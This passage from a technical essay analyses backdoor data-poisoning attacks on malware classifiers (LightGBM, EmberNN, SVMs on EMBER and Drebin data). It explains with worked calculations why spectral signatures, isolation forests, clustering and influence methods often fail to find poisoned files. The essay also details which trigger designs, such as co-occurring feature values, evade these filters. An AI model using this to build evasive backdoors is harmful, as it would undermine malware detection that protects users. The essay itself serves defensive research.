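Wx + b = W_T x_T + W_R x_R + b,

where x_T stands for the trigger's features and x_R for all the others. Every triggered file has the same values in x_T, so the term W_T x_T is the same vector for all of them. It moves them all in one direction, and the weights W_T determine how far.

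Training can make those weights large because each step adjusts them to reduce the model's errors. Poisoned files all have the same label and identical values in the trigger's features, so they push W_T in nearly the same direction. Clean files vary in those features, so their effects on W_T partly cancel out. This process doesn't distinguish a trigger from a genuine sign of benign software.

The effect can be very large. When Tran and colleagues added marked planes to the bird class, the class's average representation moved by 6.2 units. Assuming 500 planes among 5,000 birds, as in their plots, the planes' average must have been about 68 units from the birds' average, which was only 79 units long. Some of that gap presumably comes from planes not looking like birds, but the raw pixels showed no usable separation.

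Clean-label poisoning probably weakens the effect. If the network already classifies a poisoned file as benign with high confidence because of its ordinary features, the error on that file is close to zero and W_T may never grow much.

### One file through a hundred trees

Anderson and Roth's LightGBM model has 100 trees with 31 leaves each, and so 30 tests each. Take the 33,334-byte file described earlier. The first tree might test whether it is larger than 50,000 bytes, then whether it imports more than 30 functions, and so on until the file reaches a leaf, say number 17. (These tests are invented.) The other 99 trees do the same with tests of their own. The model ends up with a list of 100 leaf numbers and a score, which Brophy, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees*, write as a sum:

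f(x) = f₀ + θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ₁₀₀,

where f₀ is a starting estimate and each θ is the value stored in the leaf that the file reached in that tree.

Each tree tests the original features rather than another tree's output. Earlier trees affect later ones only during training, and only through each sample's current score, a single number the algorithm uses to work out what the next tree should correct. A hidden layer instead passes on a vector, each entry of which can combine thousands of features.

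Trees do amplify a trigger. A test on one of the trigger's features can send every poisoned file to the same side, and the leaf they reach can have a strongly benign value. But this only changes the score, and the trees have no learned space in which the poisoned files have moved together.

A defender could run spectral signatures on the scores, but each score is a single number, so the filter would only remove the benign files whose scores are furthest from the average. Some of these would be clean programs that the model nearly misclassified as malware, and the poisoned files would probably be hard to distinguish from the many clean files that also score as clearly benign.

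The linear SVM has even less to offer, since it computes one weighted sum per app, with no leaf positions.

A defender who wants to use the filters anyway needs some other set of vectors. The separability theorem of Tran and colleagues holds for any two groups of vectors with finite variances, whether or not they come from a network, so it formally applies to any substitute that gives each sample a vector. Filtering then depends on whether the gap between clean and poisoned samples is large enough compared with the spread within each group.

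### Raw features

The simplest substitute for a learned representation is the feature vector itself. It keeps everything the model could have used, including the trigger's exact values, but does not amplify the trigger's signal. The gap between poisoned and clean samples is only what the attacker's changes produce, and the spread among clean samples includes every difference between benign programs, relevant or not. Severi, Kratkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments*, conclude from the earlier attempt to apply these filters to malware features that they are not effective outside the model's representation space.

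### Leaf positions

The list of leaves that a file reaches is closer to a learned representation, because training chose the tests that lead to them. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) point out in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles* that this list fully determines the prediction. One-hot encoding turns it into a vector with an entry for each of the 3,100 leaves, with 1s for the 100 leaves the file reached and 0s elsewhere. The squared distance between two files is then twice the number of trees in which they reach different leaves.

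The encoding usefully ignores features that the trees never test and is unaffected by differences in feature scale. But it discards the leaf values and all differences within a leaf. Two leaves with almost the same value are as far apart as a strongly benign leaf and a strongly malicious one, so a trigger gets no extra weight for having a strong effect.

The encoding also limits the squared gap between the clean and poisoned averages to 200, the squared distance between two files that differ in all 100 trees. With 2% of the samples poisoned, the theorem requires a squared gap of 300σ². If just two trees split the clean benign files in the same way, with half reaching one leaf and half another, σ² is at least 1 and the theorem can't guarantee anything, though the filter might still work.

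A small invented example shows what can happen. There are 1,000 files labelled benign, of which 20 are poisoned, and three features, a, b and c. The trigger sets a to 7 and b to 3, and leaves c alone. Tree 1 tests whether a is above 5 and, if so, whether b is above 2. Tree 2 tests only b and tree 3 only c. The cells give the number of clean and poisoned files in each leaf:

| Leaf | Rare-value trigger: clean / poisoned | Co-occurring-value trigger: clean / poisoned |
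|---|---|---|
| Tree 1: low a | 882 / 0 | 882 / 0 |
| Tree 1: high a, low b | 98 / 0 | 20 / 0 |
| Tree 1: high a, high b | 0 / 20 | 78 / 20 |
| Tree 2: low b | 882 / 0 | 882 / 0 |
| Tree 2: high b | 98 / 20 | 98 / 20 |
| Tree 3: low c | 490 / 10 | 490 / 10 |
| Tree 3: high c | 490 / 10 | 490 / 10 |

With the rare-value trigger, no clean file combines a high a with a high b, so one leaf of tree 1 contains all the poisoned files and no clean ones. With the co-occurring-value trigger, 78 clean files share that leaf with the poisoned files. The same clean files also share the poisoned files' leaf in tree 2, and tree 3 doesn't separate the two groups either, so no filter that uses only leaf positions could tell them apart.

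Spectral signatures would fail in both cases. If c is unrelated to a and b, the direction of greatest variation is the even split in tree 3, which has a variance of 0.5, compared with at most 0.42 for any direction within the other two trees. Every file gets the same score along the tree 3 direction, so the filter does no better than removing files at random, even when one leaf identifies the poison perfectly.

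Brophy and colleagues describe a weighted encoding that changes this. It divides each entry by the number of training samples in the leaf, so that sharing a small leaf counts for more. They compare it to the values from a network's second-to-last layer. In the example (counting only the files labelled benign), the weighting gives the 20 poisoned files the highest scores when the trigger is rare. But with the co-occurring-value trigger, the smallest leaf holds 20 clean files, and the filter picks those instead. The weighting favours anything in a small leaf, which on real data would include a lot of unusual but legitimate software.

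Researchers have used leaf positions to find other kinds of anomaly. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) defines the proximity of two samples in a random forest as the fraction of trees in which they reach the same leaf. A sample with a low average proximity to others of its class may be an outlier, according to *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022). This measure, too, would depend on how many clean files reach the same leaves as the poison.

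Devos and colleagues look for adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool a trained model. They compare the leaves a new input reaches with those reached by correctly classified training samples that have the same predicted label, and count the differences from the closest match. Most possible combinations of leaves never occur in training, so an altered input is likely to produce an unfamiliar one. On a housing dataset with only eight features, eight small trees allowed 385,214 combinations, but there were only about 20,600 examples. The researchers report better detection than four competing methods, including an isolation forest.

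That method relies on clean training data. If the training data were poisoned, the correctly classified benign samples would include poisoned files. A poisoned file's nearest match could well be another poisoned file, so the trigger's combination of leaves would not look unusual.

### Attributions

SHAP values restore some of what the leaf encoding loses. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents a fast method for computing them exactly for trees. It can explain a prediction by a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features in 0.08 seconds. Each file gets a vector with one attribution per feature, and a filter can run on these vectors.

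All the entries are in the units of the model's output, so a file size can be compared with a yes-or-no flag. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) explains that a change in a feature affects the clustering only if it affects the prediction. This is the closest trees come to the amplification in a hidden layer. The drawback is that files with different feature values look identical if they pass and fail the same tests.

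A file's attributions also limit how much a trigger can stand out, because they must add up to the difference between the file's score and the average score. If a benign file already scores −6, where lower means more benign, and the trigger takes it to −8, its attributions change by only 2 in total. The same trigger might move malware from 5 to −3, but triggered malware isn't in the training data, so the filter can't inspect it.

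For a linear model the effect of using attributions is easy to work out. If a string has weight w and a share p of clean apps contain it, the attribution for an app with the trigger differs from the clean average by w(1 − p), and the clean standard deviation is w√(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives

√((1 − p)/p),

in which the weight has cancelled out. A string found in 10% of clean apps puts the triggered ones 3 standard deviations away and one found in 1% about 10, however much the model relies on it. Attributions therefore help only by shrinking the features that the model doesn't use. They can't make a common value unusual.

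The nearest direct test used images and a neural network. Schulth, Berghoff and Neu (2022), in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering*, divided a class of traffic signs into two clusters, using either hidden-layer values or maps of how much each pixel contributed to the prediction. The poisoned signs had the wrong label. In each cell below, the first figure is the poison recall and the second is the false-removal rate:

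| Share of class poisoned | Hidden-layer values | Attribution maps |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 99.3% / 27.5% | 100% / 0% |
| 10% | 96.2% / 13.8% | 92.9% / 0% |
| 5% | 20.7% / 40.1% | 90.8% / 0.1% |
| 2% | 0% / 46.0% | 0% / 46.1% |

Attributions clearly helped at 5% poisoning. At 2%, both versions missed all the poison and discarded nearly half of the clean images. Splitting the data into two clusters isn't a good way to find a very small group, whichever vectors are used. Schulth and colleagues also used a distance measure to match triggers that appear in different places in the images, and this has no obvious equivalent for malware features.

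### A surrogate network

The remaining option is to train a surrogate neural network on the same data, use its hidden-layer activations to filter out poisoned samples, and then train the trees or the SVM on what is left. These activations are the input the filters were designed for. The surrogate has to learn the trigger, but it doesn't have to make the same decisions as the final model because it is only used for filtering. In the experiments of Tajalli and colleagues, the same attack usually worked about as well on XGBoost as on the networks, which suggests that different types of model often learn the same trigger. For EMBER, EmberNN could serve as the surrogate.

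But the defender cannot directly see what the final model has learned. If the trees pick up a trigger that the network ignores, the filter will find nothing. The result also depends on which layer of the network the filter inspects. *FLARE* (2024) plots image networks trained on data with 10% poison. Under one attack, clean and poisoned samples were separate in the early and middle layers but less so in the deeper ones, where these filters normally look. Under another, they were hard to separate in most layers.

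A surrogate model gives the defender a hidden layer to inspect, but correctly labelled poison may not stand out in it. Results on this kind of poison are mixed. In *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), spectral signatures flagged 135 images in a class that contained 100 poisoned ones. For most pairs of classes, none of the flagged images was poisoned, and in the best case the filter found almost half of the poison. Discarding 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones, so the filter was usually worse than chance. By contrast, Schulth and colleagues report that activation clustering did well against correctly labelled poison on traffic signs. However, the attacker had first distorted those images to make them harder to classify, which may have made them easier to find.

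### Tracing a prediction back to training samples

Influence estimation avoids the need for a vector by asking how much each training sample affected a given prediction. Brophy and colleagues adapted several such methods from neural networks to boosted trees and tested them on 22 datasets. The one they recommend, BoostIn, adds up a training sample's effects over all the trees in which it shares a leaf with the file being classified. The effect on the value of a shared leaf is proportional to

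(g + hθ) / (Σh + λ),

where θ is the leaf's value, g and h are the first and second derivatives of the training sample's loss, Σh is the total of h over the leaf and λ is a constant.

With the usual loss function, a benign sample that the model gives a probability p of being malware has g = p and h = p(1 − p). Both approach zero as the model becomes confident that the sample is benign. A clean-label poison that already looks benign therefore has little estimated influence in the later trees, and it shares that influence with every other file in its leaf.

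Brophy and colleagues searched for wrong labels, which is the closest they came to testing for poison. They flipped 40% of the training labels and ranked the samples by how much each one harmed predictions on a validation set. BoostIn and a simplified version of an older method did best, but only slightly better than checking the samples with the highest loss first. Neither ranking by harm nor ranking by loss suits clean-label poison, which has correct labels, low loss and almost no effect on predictions for clean files.

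They also found that retraining without one sample at a time, often considered the gold standard, was poor at finding influential groups. Removing its two top-ranked samples had less effect on average than removing the first alone. Poisoned files create a backdoor together, and leaving out one of several thousand similar files would hardly weaken it.

Influence estimates might be more useful after an attack, when a defender who has caught a piece of malware with the trigger could look for the training files that pushed its score towards benign. A filter has to find the poison without such an example. No published test appears to have used leaf encodings, tree proximities or tree influence estimates to find backdoor poison in malware data.

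### Repairing the model instead of the data

Some defences skip the search for poisoned samples and try to remove the backdoor from the trained model. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) do this for neural malware detectors in *PBP*. They found that the trigger shifted the values of certain neurons much further in a backdoored EmberNN than in a clean one, with the shift growing from layer to layer. Their method uses a small set of clean data to identify suspect neurons, then continues training on that data but reverses the direction of the updates to those neurons. With clean data equal to 1% of the training set, it reduced the attack success rate from 100% to almost zero.

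PBP needs neurons to inspect and weights to adjust gradually, so it can't repair LightGBM. In their 2024 paper, Severi and colleagues had the same problem with Selective Amnesia, a repair method that makes a network forget its task and the backdoor, then reteaches it the task from clean data. For botnet traffic detection, they tested it only on the neural network, because continued training of this kind is not well defined for random forests and boosted trees. Even for the network, clean data equal to 1% of the training set was not enough. With 5%, the attack success rate fell from about 65% to 30%.

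Boosted trees allow a different kind of repair. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* reports that deleting the poisoned samples' contribution from a trained model, without retraining from scratch, lowered the attack success rate to that of a clean model. This repair requires knowing which samples to delete, as the experimenters did.

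## How unequal scales, sparse bits and irrelevant features hide a trigger

A defender whose model has no latent representations can still run the filters on the raw feature vectors. The calculations below illustrate what then happens to the trigger. They use invented files and simplified assumptions, except where a figure comes from a named source.

### The feature with the largest numbers takes over

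Here are six files labelled benign. File F is poisoned with a trigger that sets the number of sections to 33. The last two columns give each file's spectral-signature score, first on the raw numbers and then after standardising (subtracting each feature's average and dividing by its standard deviation).

| File | Timestamp | Size in bytes | Sections | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
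| A | 1,100,000,000 | 300,000 | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 3.9 |
| B | 1,200,000,000 | 1,500,000 | 6 | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.0 |
| C | 1,300,000,000 | 400,000 | 4 | 8 × 10⁵ | 0.7 |
| D | 1,400,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 7 | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 2.7 |
| E | 1,500,000,000 | 800,000 | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁶ | 0.5 |
| F (poisoned) | 1,300,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 33 | about 0 | 0.2 |

F is easy to spot in the table, but a filter run on the raw numbers would discard it last. The variance of the timestamps is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶, against 3.6 × 10¹¹ for the sizes and 107 for the section counts, so the direction of greatest variation is less than a tenth of a degree from the timestamp axis. The filter therefore just ranks files by how far their timestamps are from the average, and would discard A and E first.

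If the timestamp were dropped, the file size would cause the same problem. The hashed section properties would be next, because Anderson and Roth use 50 entries for the sizes of a file's sections and another 50 for the space those sections take up in memory, all in bytes.

### What standardising, clipping and ranking change

Standardising gives every feature a variance of 1, so units no longer matter. In the table, however, F still comes fifth out of six because the filter now responds to a chance correlation of 0.32 between the timestamps and sizes.

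F has also hidden itself to some extent. Its section count is about 27 standard deviations above the average of the five clean files, but including F raises the standard deviation from about 1 to about 10. After standardising, F is only 2.2 standard deviations above the overall average. The same thing happens in large datasets. If a share ε of the files is poisoned, the gap between the poisoned and clean averages in any one standardised feature can't exceed

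1 / √(ε(1 − ε)),

which is 7.1 for 2% poison, however extreme the trigger's value.

This limits what a small trigger can do. The variance of 17 standardised features can't exceed 17 in any direction, and it only reaches 17 if they are all perfectly correlated. If the 256 entries in EMBER's byte histogram have an average pairwise correlation of r, their variance in some direction is at least 1 + 255r, which exceeds 17 once r is above about 0.06.

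Correlations of that size seem likely. In the sample record that Anderson and Roth print, the byte value 0 occurs 3,818 times in a file of 33,334 bytes, and the value 1 only 155 times. A compressed file contains all byte values in roughly equal shares. Compressed programs therefore have a smaller share of zeros than ordinary ones and larger shares of most other values, so those other entries rise together. Spectral signatures would then separate compressed files from uncompressed ones.

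Standardising also does little about extreme values in clean files. *Sparsity Brings Vulnerabilities* (Tian, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) reports that most EMBER features span a very wide range and roughly follow a power law, with most files at low values and a few at far higher ones. One remedy is clipping, which replaces values beyond a limit with the limit itself. Tian and colleagues clipped values as a first step in compressing the feature space, which reduced the range for the number of writable sections from roughly 0–100 to 0–5. Another is to replace each value with its rank, so that only the order of the files counts.

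Both remedies stop a few odd clean files from dominating, but they also stop a rare-value trigger from dominating. In the table of six files, ranking would leave F just one place above D, which has 7 sections. The next table shows the best case for the defender, in which a trigger sets 17 features to the most extreme values possible. It assumes that 2% of the files are poisoned and that the 17 features are otherwise uncorrelated and have few tied values.

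| Treatment | Largest gap per feature, in standard deviations | Variance along the trigger's direction | Average correlation in the byte histogram that would outweigh it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standardised | 7.1 | 17 | 0.063 |
| Clipped at 3 standard deviations | 3 | 4.0 | 0.012 |
| Ranked | 1.7 | 2.0 | 0.004 |

So the treatments that handle heavy tails best leave the least of the trigger. A trigger made of co-occurring values starts with smaller gaps than these, and none of the three treatments can enlarge them much. Utomo and colleagues standardised their features before filtering and found that an isolation forest missed most poison with triggers of this kind. An isolation forest gives the same results with or without standardising, so this finding doesn't show whether standardising helps.

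SPECTRE's robust whitening would also remove the correlations, but the number of samples it needs grows with the square of the number of features. Reducing the features from 2,351 to 32 lowers that number by a factor of about 5,400, so robust whitening is much more realistic on a small selection of features than on the full vector.

### Eight cuts among 2,351 features

The shape of a feature's distribution affects an isolation forest, even though its units do not, because each cut falls at random between the feature's lowest and highest values. Suppose 255 of the 256 files in a subsample are smaller than 5 MB and the last is 100 MB, the upper limit that Joyce and colleagues set for EMBER2024. About 95% of cuts on file size will fall between 5 and 100 MB and separate only the large file from the rest. Such a cut leaves a poisoned 1 MB file with the other 254 small files and uses up one of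 the eight cuts allowed.

A logarithmic scale reduces the waste. If the smallest file is 10 kB, only about a third of cuts on the logarithm of the size would fall in that stretch. Ranking the values nearly eliminates the waste, but it also makes extreme values harder to separate. If five poisoned files share a value twice as high as any clean file's, half of all cuts on that feature separate them from the rest on the original scale, but only about 1.2% do after ranking.

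Some evidence that wasted cuts matter in practice comes from astronomy. The review *Machine Learning in Astronomy* (2019) describes one comparison in which the isolation forest found only the most obvious outliers. In later work, it matched a stronger method once the cuts were restricted to the range between the 10th and 90th percentiles. Astronomical data isn't malware data, but the unrestricted range would cause even more trouble with power-law features.

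Irrelevant features are a bigger problem. If a trigger uses 17 of 2,351 features, a single random cut falls on one of them 0.7% of the time. The chance that at least one of eight cuts does is

1 − (1 − 17/2,351)⁸ ≈ 5.6%.

If 10 of 32 features belong to the trigger, the chance is

1 − (1 − 10/32)⁸ ≈ 95%.

In a forest of 100 trees, the trigger could affect a poisoned file's path in about 6 trees in one case and about 95 in the other.

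Suppose, generously, that a cut on a trigger feature shortens the path by five cuts on average, and that the path would otherwise have the expected length of 10.2. With 2,351 features, the average path falls by less than 0.3 and the anomaly score rises from 0.50 to 0.51, a change that ordinary differences between clean files would easily hide. With 32 features, the score rises to 0.69.

A trigger shortens a file's path only if a cut lands on a trigger feature and falls between the trigger's value and most of the clean values. No single cut can do that if the trigger's value is in the middle of the range. One trigger that Severi and colleagues print includes a file size of about 1.2 million bytes and a timestamp from September 2011. Few clean files will have exactly that timestamp, but plenty will have earlier and later ones. The timestamp is therefore rare but not extreme, and an isolation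 forest is much better at finding extreme values.

### Are isolation forests robust to irrelevant features?

*Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (2024), a survey, lists robustness to irrelevant attributes among the strengths of isolation methods, which seems to contradict the calculation above. The claim is reasonable for anomalies that differ from normal data in many features, since a random cut then has a good chance of picking a useful one. It's much less plausible for a file that differs in 17 of 2,351 features.

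The textbook chapter *High-Dimensional Outlier Detection* plots the same data four times, using a different pair of features each time. One point is an obvious outlier in the first plot and another is in the fourth, but both look ordinary in the remaining plots. Adding up distances over all the features would make the informative pair hard to detect among the others. *PIDForest* (Gopalan, Sharan and Wieder, 2019) makes a similar point about monitoring computers, where an anomaly often shows up in only a few of the many measurements.

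PIDForest addresses this by searching at each step for the feature and cut points that best divide the data into crowded and empty regions, rather than choosing features at random, so it seldom uses an irrelevant feature. In the paper's comparison, it was the best method on 6 of 12 real datasets, and no other method was best on more than 3.

In *Revisiting randomized choices in isolation forests*, Cortes (2021) tried choosing features in proportion to their kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. This raised the area under the ROC curve (the chance that an anomaly scores higher than a normal sample) from 0.83 to 0.98 on one dataset, but lowered it by about 0.01 on two others. Cortes concludes that no single method suits every type of outlier.

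Selecting features by kurtosis would probably pick the wrong ones on EMBER. A yes-or-no feature that is "yes" in 2% of files has a kurtosis of 48, while one that is "yes" in a single file out of 10,000 has a kurtosis of almost 10,000. A filter that selects for heavy tails would therefore choose features with a few extreme values over one with a value shared by thousands of poisoned files. PIDForest's search for empty regions could have a similar weakness, because clean software with power-law features also occupies many sparsely populated regions. Both methods were built for general anomaly detection, and their published benchmarks don't show how well they would work on poisoned malware data.

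### Sparse bits

Drebin vectors have no problem with units, because every entry is 0 or 1. But this also puts a ceiling on the trigger. Adding a string to an app changes one entry by 1, so a trigger of 30 strings, the size Severi and colleagues used on Android apps, can shift the average by a squared distance of at most 30. The actual shift is

(1 − p₁)² + (1 − p₂)² + … + (1 − p₃₀)²,

where each p is the share of clean apps that already contain the string. If each string occurs in half of the clean apps, the squared shift is only 7.5.

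For 2% poison, Tran and colleagues' separability condition requires a squared gap of at least 300σ². With a squared gap of 30, σ² can't be more than 0.1. A string found in a share p of apps has a variance of p(1 − p), which is above 0.1 whenever p is between about 11% and 89%. A single permission requested by a fifth of benign apps has a variance of 0.16, which breaks the condition.

The filter may still work when the condition is broken, but comparing variances directly can show whether it fails. With 2% poison, a squared gap of 30 adds 0.02 × 0.98 × 30 ≈ 0.59 to the variance along the trigger's direction. If a tenth of clean apps include an advertising library that adds the same seven strings to each, the variance along the direction of those strings is 7 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63. Spectral signatures would therefore find the library before the trigger, even if no clean app contained any of the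 trigger's strings.

Standardising makes this worse. It divides each entry by its feature's standard deviation, which is tiny for a rare string, so the rarest strings get the largest values. If one clean app contains 31 strings that no other app has, those 31 standardised features are perfectly correlated and have a variance of 31 along their shared direction. The variance from a 30-string trigger can be at most 30, so one odd app can outweigh thousands of poisoned ones. Such apps are probably not hard to find, because the names of an app's own components are often specific to its developer. Tian and colleagues collected 275,000 newer Android apps with about 2.3 million distinct features, more than 2.2 million of them component names.

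The same effect appears in Gopalan and colleagues' measure of how unusual a binary sample is. It reveals some of an app's entries, then adds the number revealed to the base-2 logarithm of the number of apps that still match. The app's score is the lowest sum that any choice of entries gives, and a lower score means a more unusual app. A clean app with a unique string scores 1, because revealing that string leaves no other candidates. Suppose 2% of 123,453 benign apps are poisoned. Even if one entry identified the poison perfectly, about 2,470 apps would still match, and the sum would be 1 + 11.3 = 12.3. The highest possible score is 16.9, so the poisoned apps are only mildly unusual, and every clean app with a unique string is far more so.

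### Constant features in a small subsample

An isolation forest has another problem on Drebin. Each tree is built from only 256 apps, which together can contain only a small part of the 545,000 strings. Apps in Tian and colleagues' collection have 41 features on average. Even if each app had 100 strings and no two apps shared any, 256 apps would contain only 25,600 different strings, less than 5% of the total, and every other feature would be 0 throughout the subsample.

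A constant feature can't divide the apps, so common implementations, including scikit-learn's, skip it and draw another. The cuts therefore fall only on features that vary. If 10,000 of the 545,000 features vary, and all 30 trigger strings are among them, the chance that eight cuts touch the trigger is about 2.4%, compared with 0.04% if every feature were equally likely to be cut. The chance rises somewhat at deeper cuts, where fewer apps remain and fewer features still vary.

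The chance is still small, and the other cuts do very little. Most of the strings that vary will occur in only one or two of the 256 apps, so a cut on one of them removes those apps and leaves the rest together. After eight such cuts, a poisoned app could still be grouped with more than 240 others. The apps isolated early are those with the most unusual strings, and these apps will tend to be large and legitimate. This fits the result from Severi and colleagues, whose isolation forest found none of the poison when run on the full Drebin vectors.

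Removing rare strings beforehand would help by leaving the forest fewer useless features to choose from. But it would also remove any trigger strings below the cutoff from both the data and the model, so any trigger left for the filter to find would consist of fairly common strings.

### Benign files that form their own clusters

Clustering methods look for groups of samples that are unusually close together. Poisoned files share the trigger's values, but in a long feature vector these few matches hardly bring them closer. With standardised features, two unrelated files have an average squared distance of 2 per feature, or 4,702 over all 2,351 features. If two poisoned files agree on 17 features and are otherwise unrelated, the average is 4,668, or 0.7% less.

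Many clean files are far closer to each other than that. Two installers made with the same tool can have the same program code and differ mainly in the data they unpack. Programs from the same compiler tend to have the same section layout, linker version and supporting code, and Anderson and Roth note that a few conventional section names are overwhelmingly common. If two such files agree on 90% of the features, their squared distance is about 470, so to a clustering method they look much more like planted copies than the poisoned files do.

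Newer feature sets may strengthen these clusters. Joyce and colleagues added entries for the Rich header, an undocumented part of many Windows programs that holds traces of how they were compiled and linked, so files built with the same tools will often match on these entries too.

They also removed near-duplicates from EMBER2024, using a hash that stays similar when two files are similar. But they compared each file only with others from the same week, and the training set covers 52 weeks. If a hundred 64-bit programs built with the same installer each had a new version every week, they could contribute 5,200 closely related files, or 2% of the benign Win64 training data. The check would also remove few poisoned files, because it compares whole files, and poisoned files can be completely different apart from the trigger.

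Limiting the clustering to 32 features, 17 of them in the trigger, makes the poison much easier to see. The average squared distance is then 64 between unrelated files and 30 between poisoned ones. However, two files from the same installer that agree on 25 of the 32 features have a squared distance of only about 14. Severi and colleagues say one reason these attacks are so hard to defend against is that dense regions created by an attack are difficult to distinguish from those that occur naturally in benign software.

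In Drebin vectors, by contrast, adding a trigger made of rare strings to two apps leaves the distance between them almost unchanged, because both change from zeros to ones in the same positions. Their distance to clean apps grows. Two unrelated apps with 41 strings each and none in common have a squared distance of 82, which rises to 112 if one of them gets a 30-string trigger. That increase is noticeable, but a clean app with 100 strings already has a squared distance of 141 from an average one, so a distance-based method would tend to single out large apps first.

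Files in a natural cluster, such as those from the same installer, agree on most of their features, including those outside the selected 32, whereas poisoned copies of unrelated programs agree only on the trigger. A defender could find clusters using those 32 features and then check how similar their members are in the rest of the vector. This check would fail if the attacker planted many variants of a single program. It would be less reliable against a trigger made of co-occurring values, because thousands of unrelated clean files may also match the trigger and join the cluster.

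## The first transfer test on Windows, Android and PDF malware data

Severi and colleagues presented their attack in a paper at the USENIX Security conference in 2021. The paper also contains what appears to be the first test of these filters on malware data. Severi's 2024 doctoral thesis, *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments*, reprints the results.

Northeastern University course slides on the paper correctly conclude that no tested defence found all the backdoors consistently, but the filters failed in different ways. The isolation forest found every poisoned file in four of its six tests and almost none in the other two, while spectral signatures mostly did about as well as discarding files at random.

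### Six poisoned models and three filters

Severi and colleagues added a trigger to 6,000 of the 300,000 benign files in the original EMBER training set, or 1% of the whole set. The trigger set all 17 features that their tool could edit in a working Windows program. They tried three versions, each with different values. Two were rare-value triggers. In the first ("rare values" in the tables below), each value was rare. In the second ("rare combination"), the values could be common individually but hardly ever occurred together. The third version was a co-occurring-value trigger. The researchers poisoned LightGBM and EmberNN with each version and tried three filters on each of the six backdoored models.

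LightGBM has no latent representations to inspect, so they needed a substitute. They chose the input features that matter most to a clean model:

1. Train a model on data known to be clean and compute its SHAP values.
2. Keep the 32 features with the highest importance.
3. Rescale these features so that all values lie between −1 and 1.
4. Run the filter on the samples labelled benign, using only the 32 features.
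5. Retrain the detector on what remains and test it on malware carrying the trigger.

This assumes that the defender has some clean labelled data and knows that the attacker will target important features. An early version of the paper gives the defender 120,000 clean samples, a generous amount equal to a fifth the size of the training set.

Cutting the vector from 2,351 features to 32 helps because it removes thousands of irrelevant features that obscured the trigger. However, the trigger used all 17 features that the tool could edit, whether or not they were important. Some of them may have fallen outside the 32, where no filter could have detected them.

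### Clean files and poison in the same column

The published table lists how many poisoned files and how many "goodware" files each filter removed. For spectral signatures, the goodware figure is 45,000 in five cases and 44,999 in the sixth, whether the filter caught 328 poisoned files or 962. Since 15% of 300,000 is 45,000, this column almost certainly counts every file the filter removed, including the poisoned ones.

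The rates below assume that the same is true of the other two filters. If their columns count only clean files, the isolation forest's false-removal rates on rare-value triggers rise by 2 percentage points. The other rates rise by 1.3 points or less, and the same filter still does best.

In each table, "random removal" is the recall to be expected from discarding the same number of files at random.

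### Spectral signatures performed at chance level or below

Severi and colleagues found the direction of greatest variation in the 32 features and removed the 15% of benign-labelled files with the highest scores. This is a much larger budget than the original rule would give. Removing 1.5 times the number of poisoned samples would have meant discarding 9,000 files, or 3%. (In the original image tests with 500 poisoned images in a class of about 5,000, the same rule does come to roughly 15%, which may be where the figure comes from.)

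| Model | Trigger | Poisons removed | Poison recall | Random removal | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | Rare values | 962 | 16.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| LightGBM | Rare combination | 961 | 16.0% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| LightGBM | Co-occurring values | 328 | 5.5% | 15.0% | 15.2% |
| EmberNN | Rare values | 906 | 15.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
| EmberNN | Rare combination | 906 | 15.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% |
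| EmberNN | Co-occurring values | 904 | 15.1% | 15.0% | 15.0% |

As in the earlier invented example, random removal would catch about 900 poisoned files, with a standard deviation of 27. The EmberNN results are indistinguishable from random removal. The best LightGBM result is a little over two standard deviations higher, but it leaves more than 5,000 poisoned files, which still make up 2% of the remaining benign data.

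The three EmberNN results are also nearly identical, even though the triggers are very different. That would make sense if the filter ranked files by features that the triggers did not change.

The rescaling step may be partly to blame. Take the number of writable sections, which ranges from about 0 to 100 in EMBER. After rescaling, a typical clean file with 3 such sections has a value of −0.94. If a trigger sets the number to 40, which is extreme for a real program, the value is −0.20. With 2% of the files poisoned, this gap adds only

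0.02 × 0.98 × 0.74² ≈ 0.011

to the variance. Even 17 features with gaps like this would add just 0.18 along their shared direction. A single yes-or-no feature that is "yes" in half of the files has a variance of 1 on the same scale. If the 32 features include even one like that, the direction of greatest variation will probably have little to do with the trigger.

With the co-occurring trigger on LightGBM, the filter did far worse than chance and raised the poisoned share of the benign data from 2.0% to 2.2%. This is probably because the trigger overwrites up to 17 values, some of them unusual, with values common in benign software. That moves the altered files towards the middle of the data, so a filter that removes the files furthest from the middle tends to keep them.

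### Density clustering removed 31–46% of the benign data

Severi and colleagues replaced activation clustering with HDBSCAN, which groups samples by density. It estimates how crowded the space around each sample is, then raises the required density step by step and keeps the groups that hold together longest. The researchers expected the poisoned files to form a tight cluster because they share the trigger's values. Unlike k-means, HDBSCAN doesn't require the number of clusters to be set in advance.

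They set the minimum cluster size to 3,000 files, or 1% of the benign data, and required at least 600 files to form a dense region. They then computed silhouette scores, as in activation clustering, and removed files from each cluster at random with a probability that depended on the cluster's score.

| Model | Trigger | Poisons removed | Poison recall | Random removal | False-removal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
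| LightGBM | Rare values | 3,825 | 63.8% | 34.1% | 33.5% |
| LightGBM | Rare combination | 3,372 | 56.2% | 31.1% | 30.6% |
| LightGBM | Co-occurring values | 1,607 | 26.8% | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| EmberNN | Rare values | 3,075 | 51.3% | 45.9% | 45.8% |
| EmberNN | Rare combination | 2,499 | 41.7% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| EmberNN | Co-occurring values | 1,610 | 26.8% | 40.1% | 40.4% |

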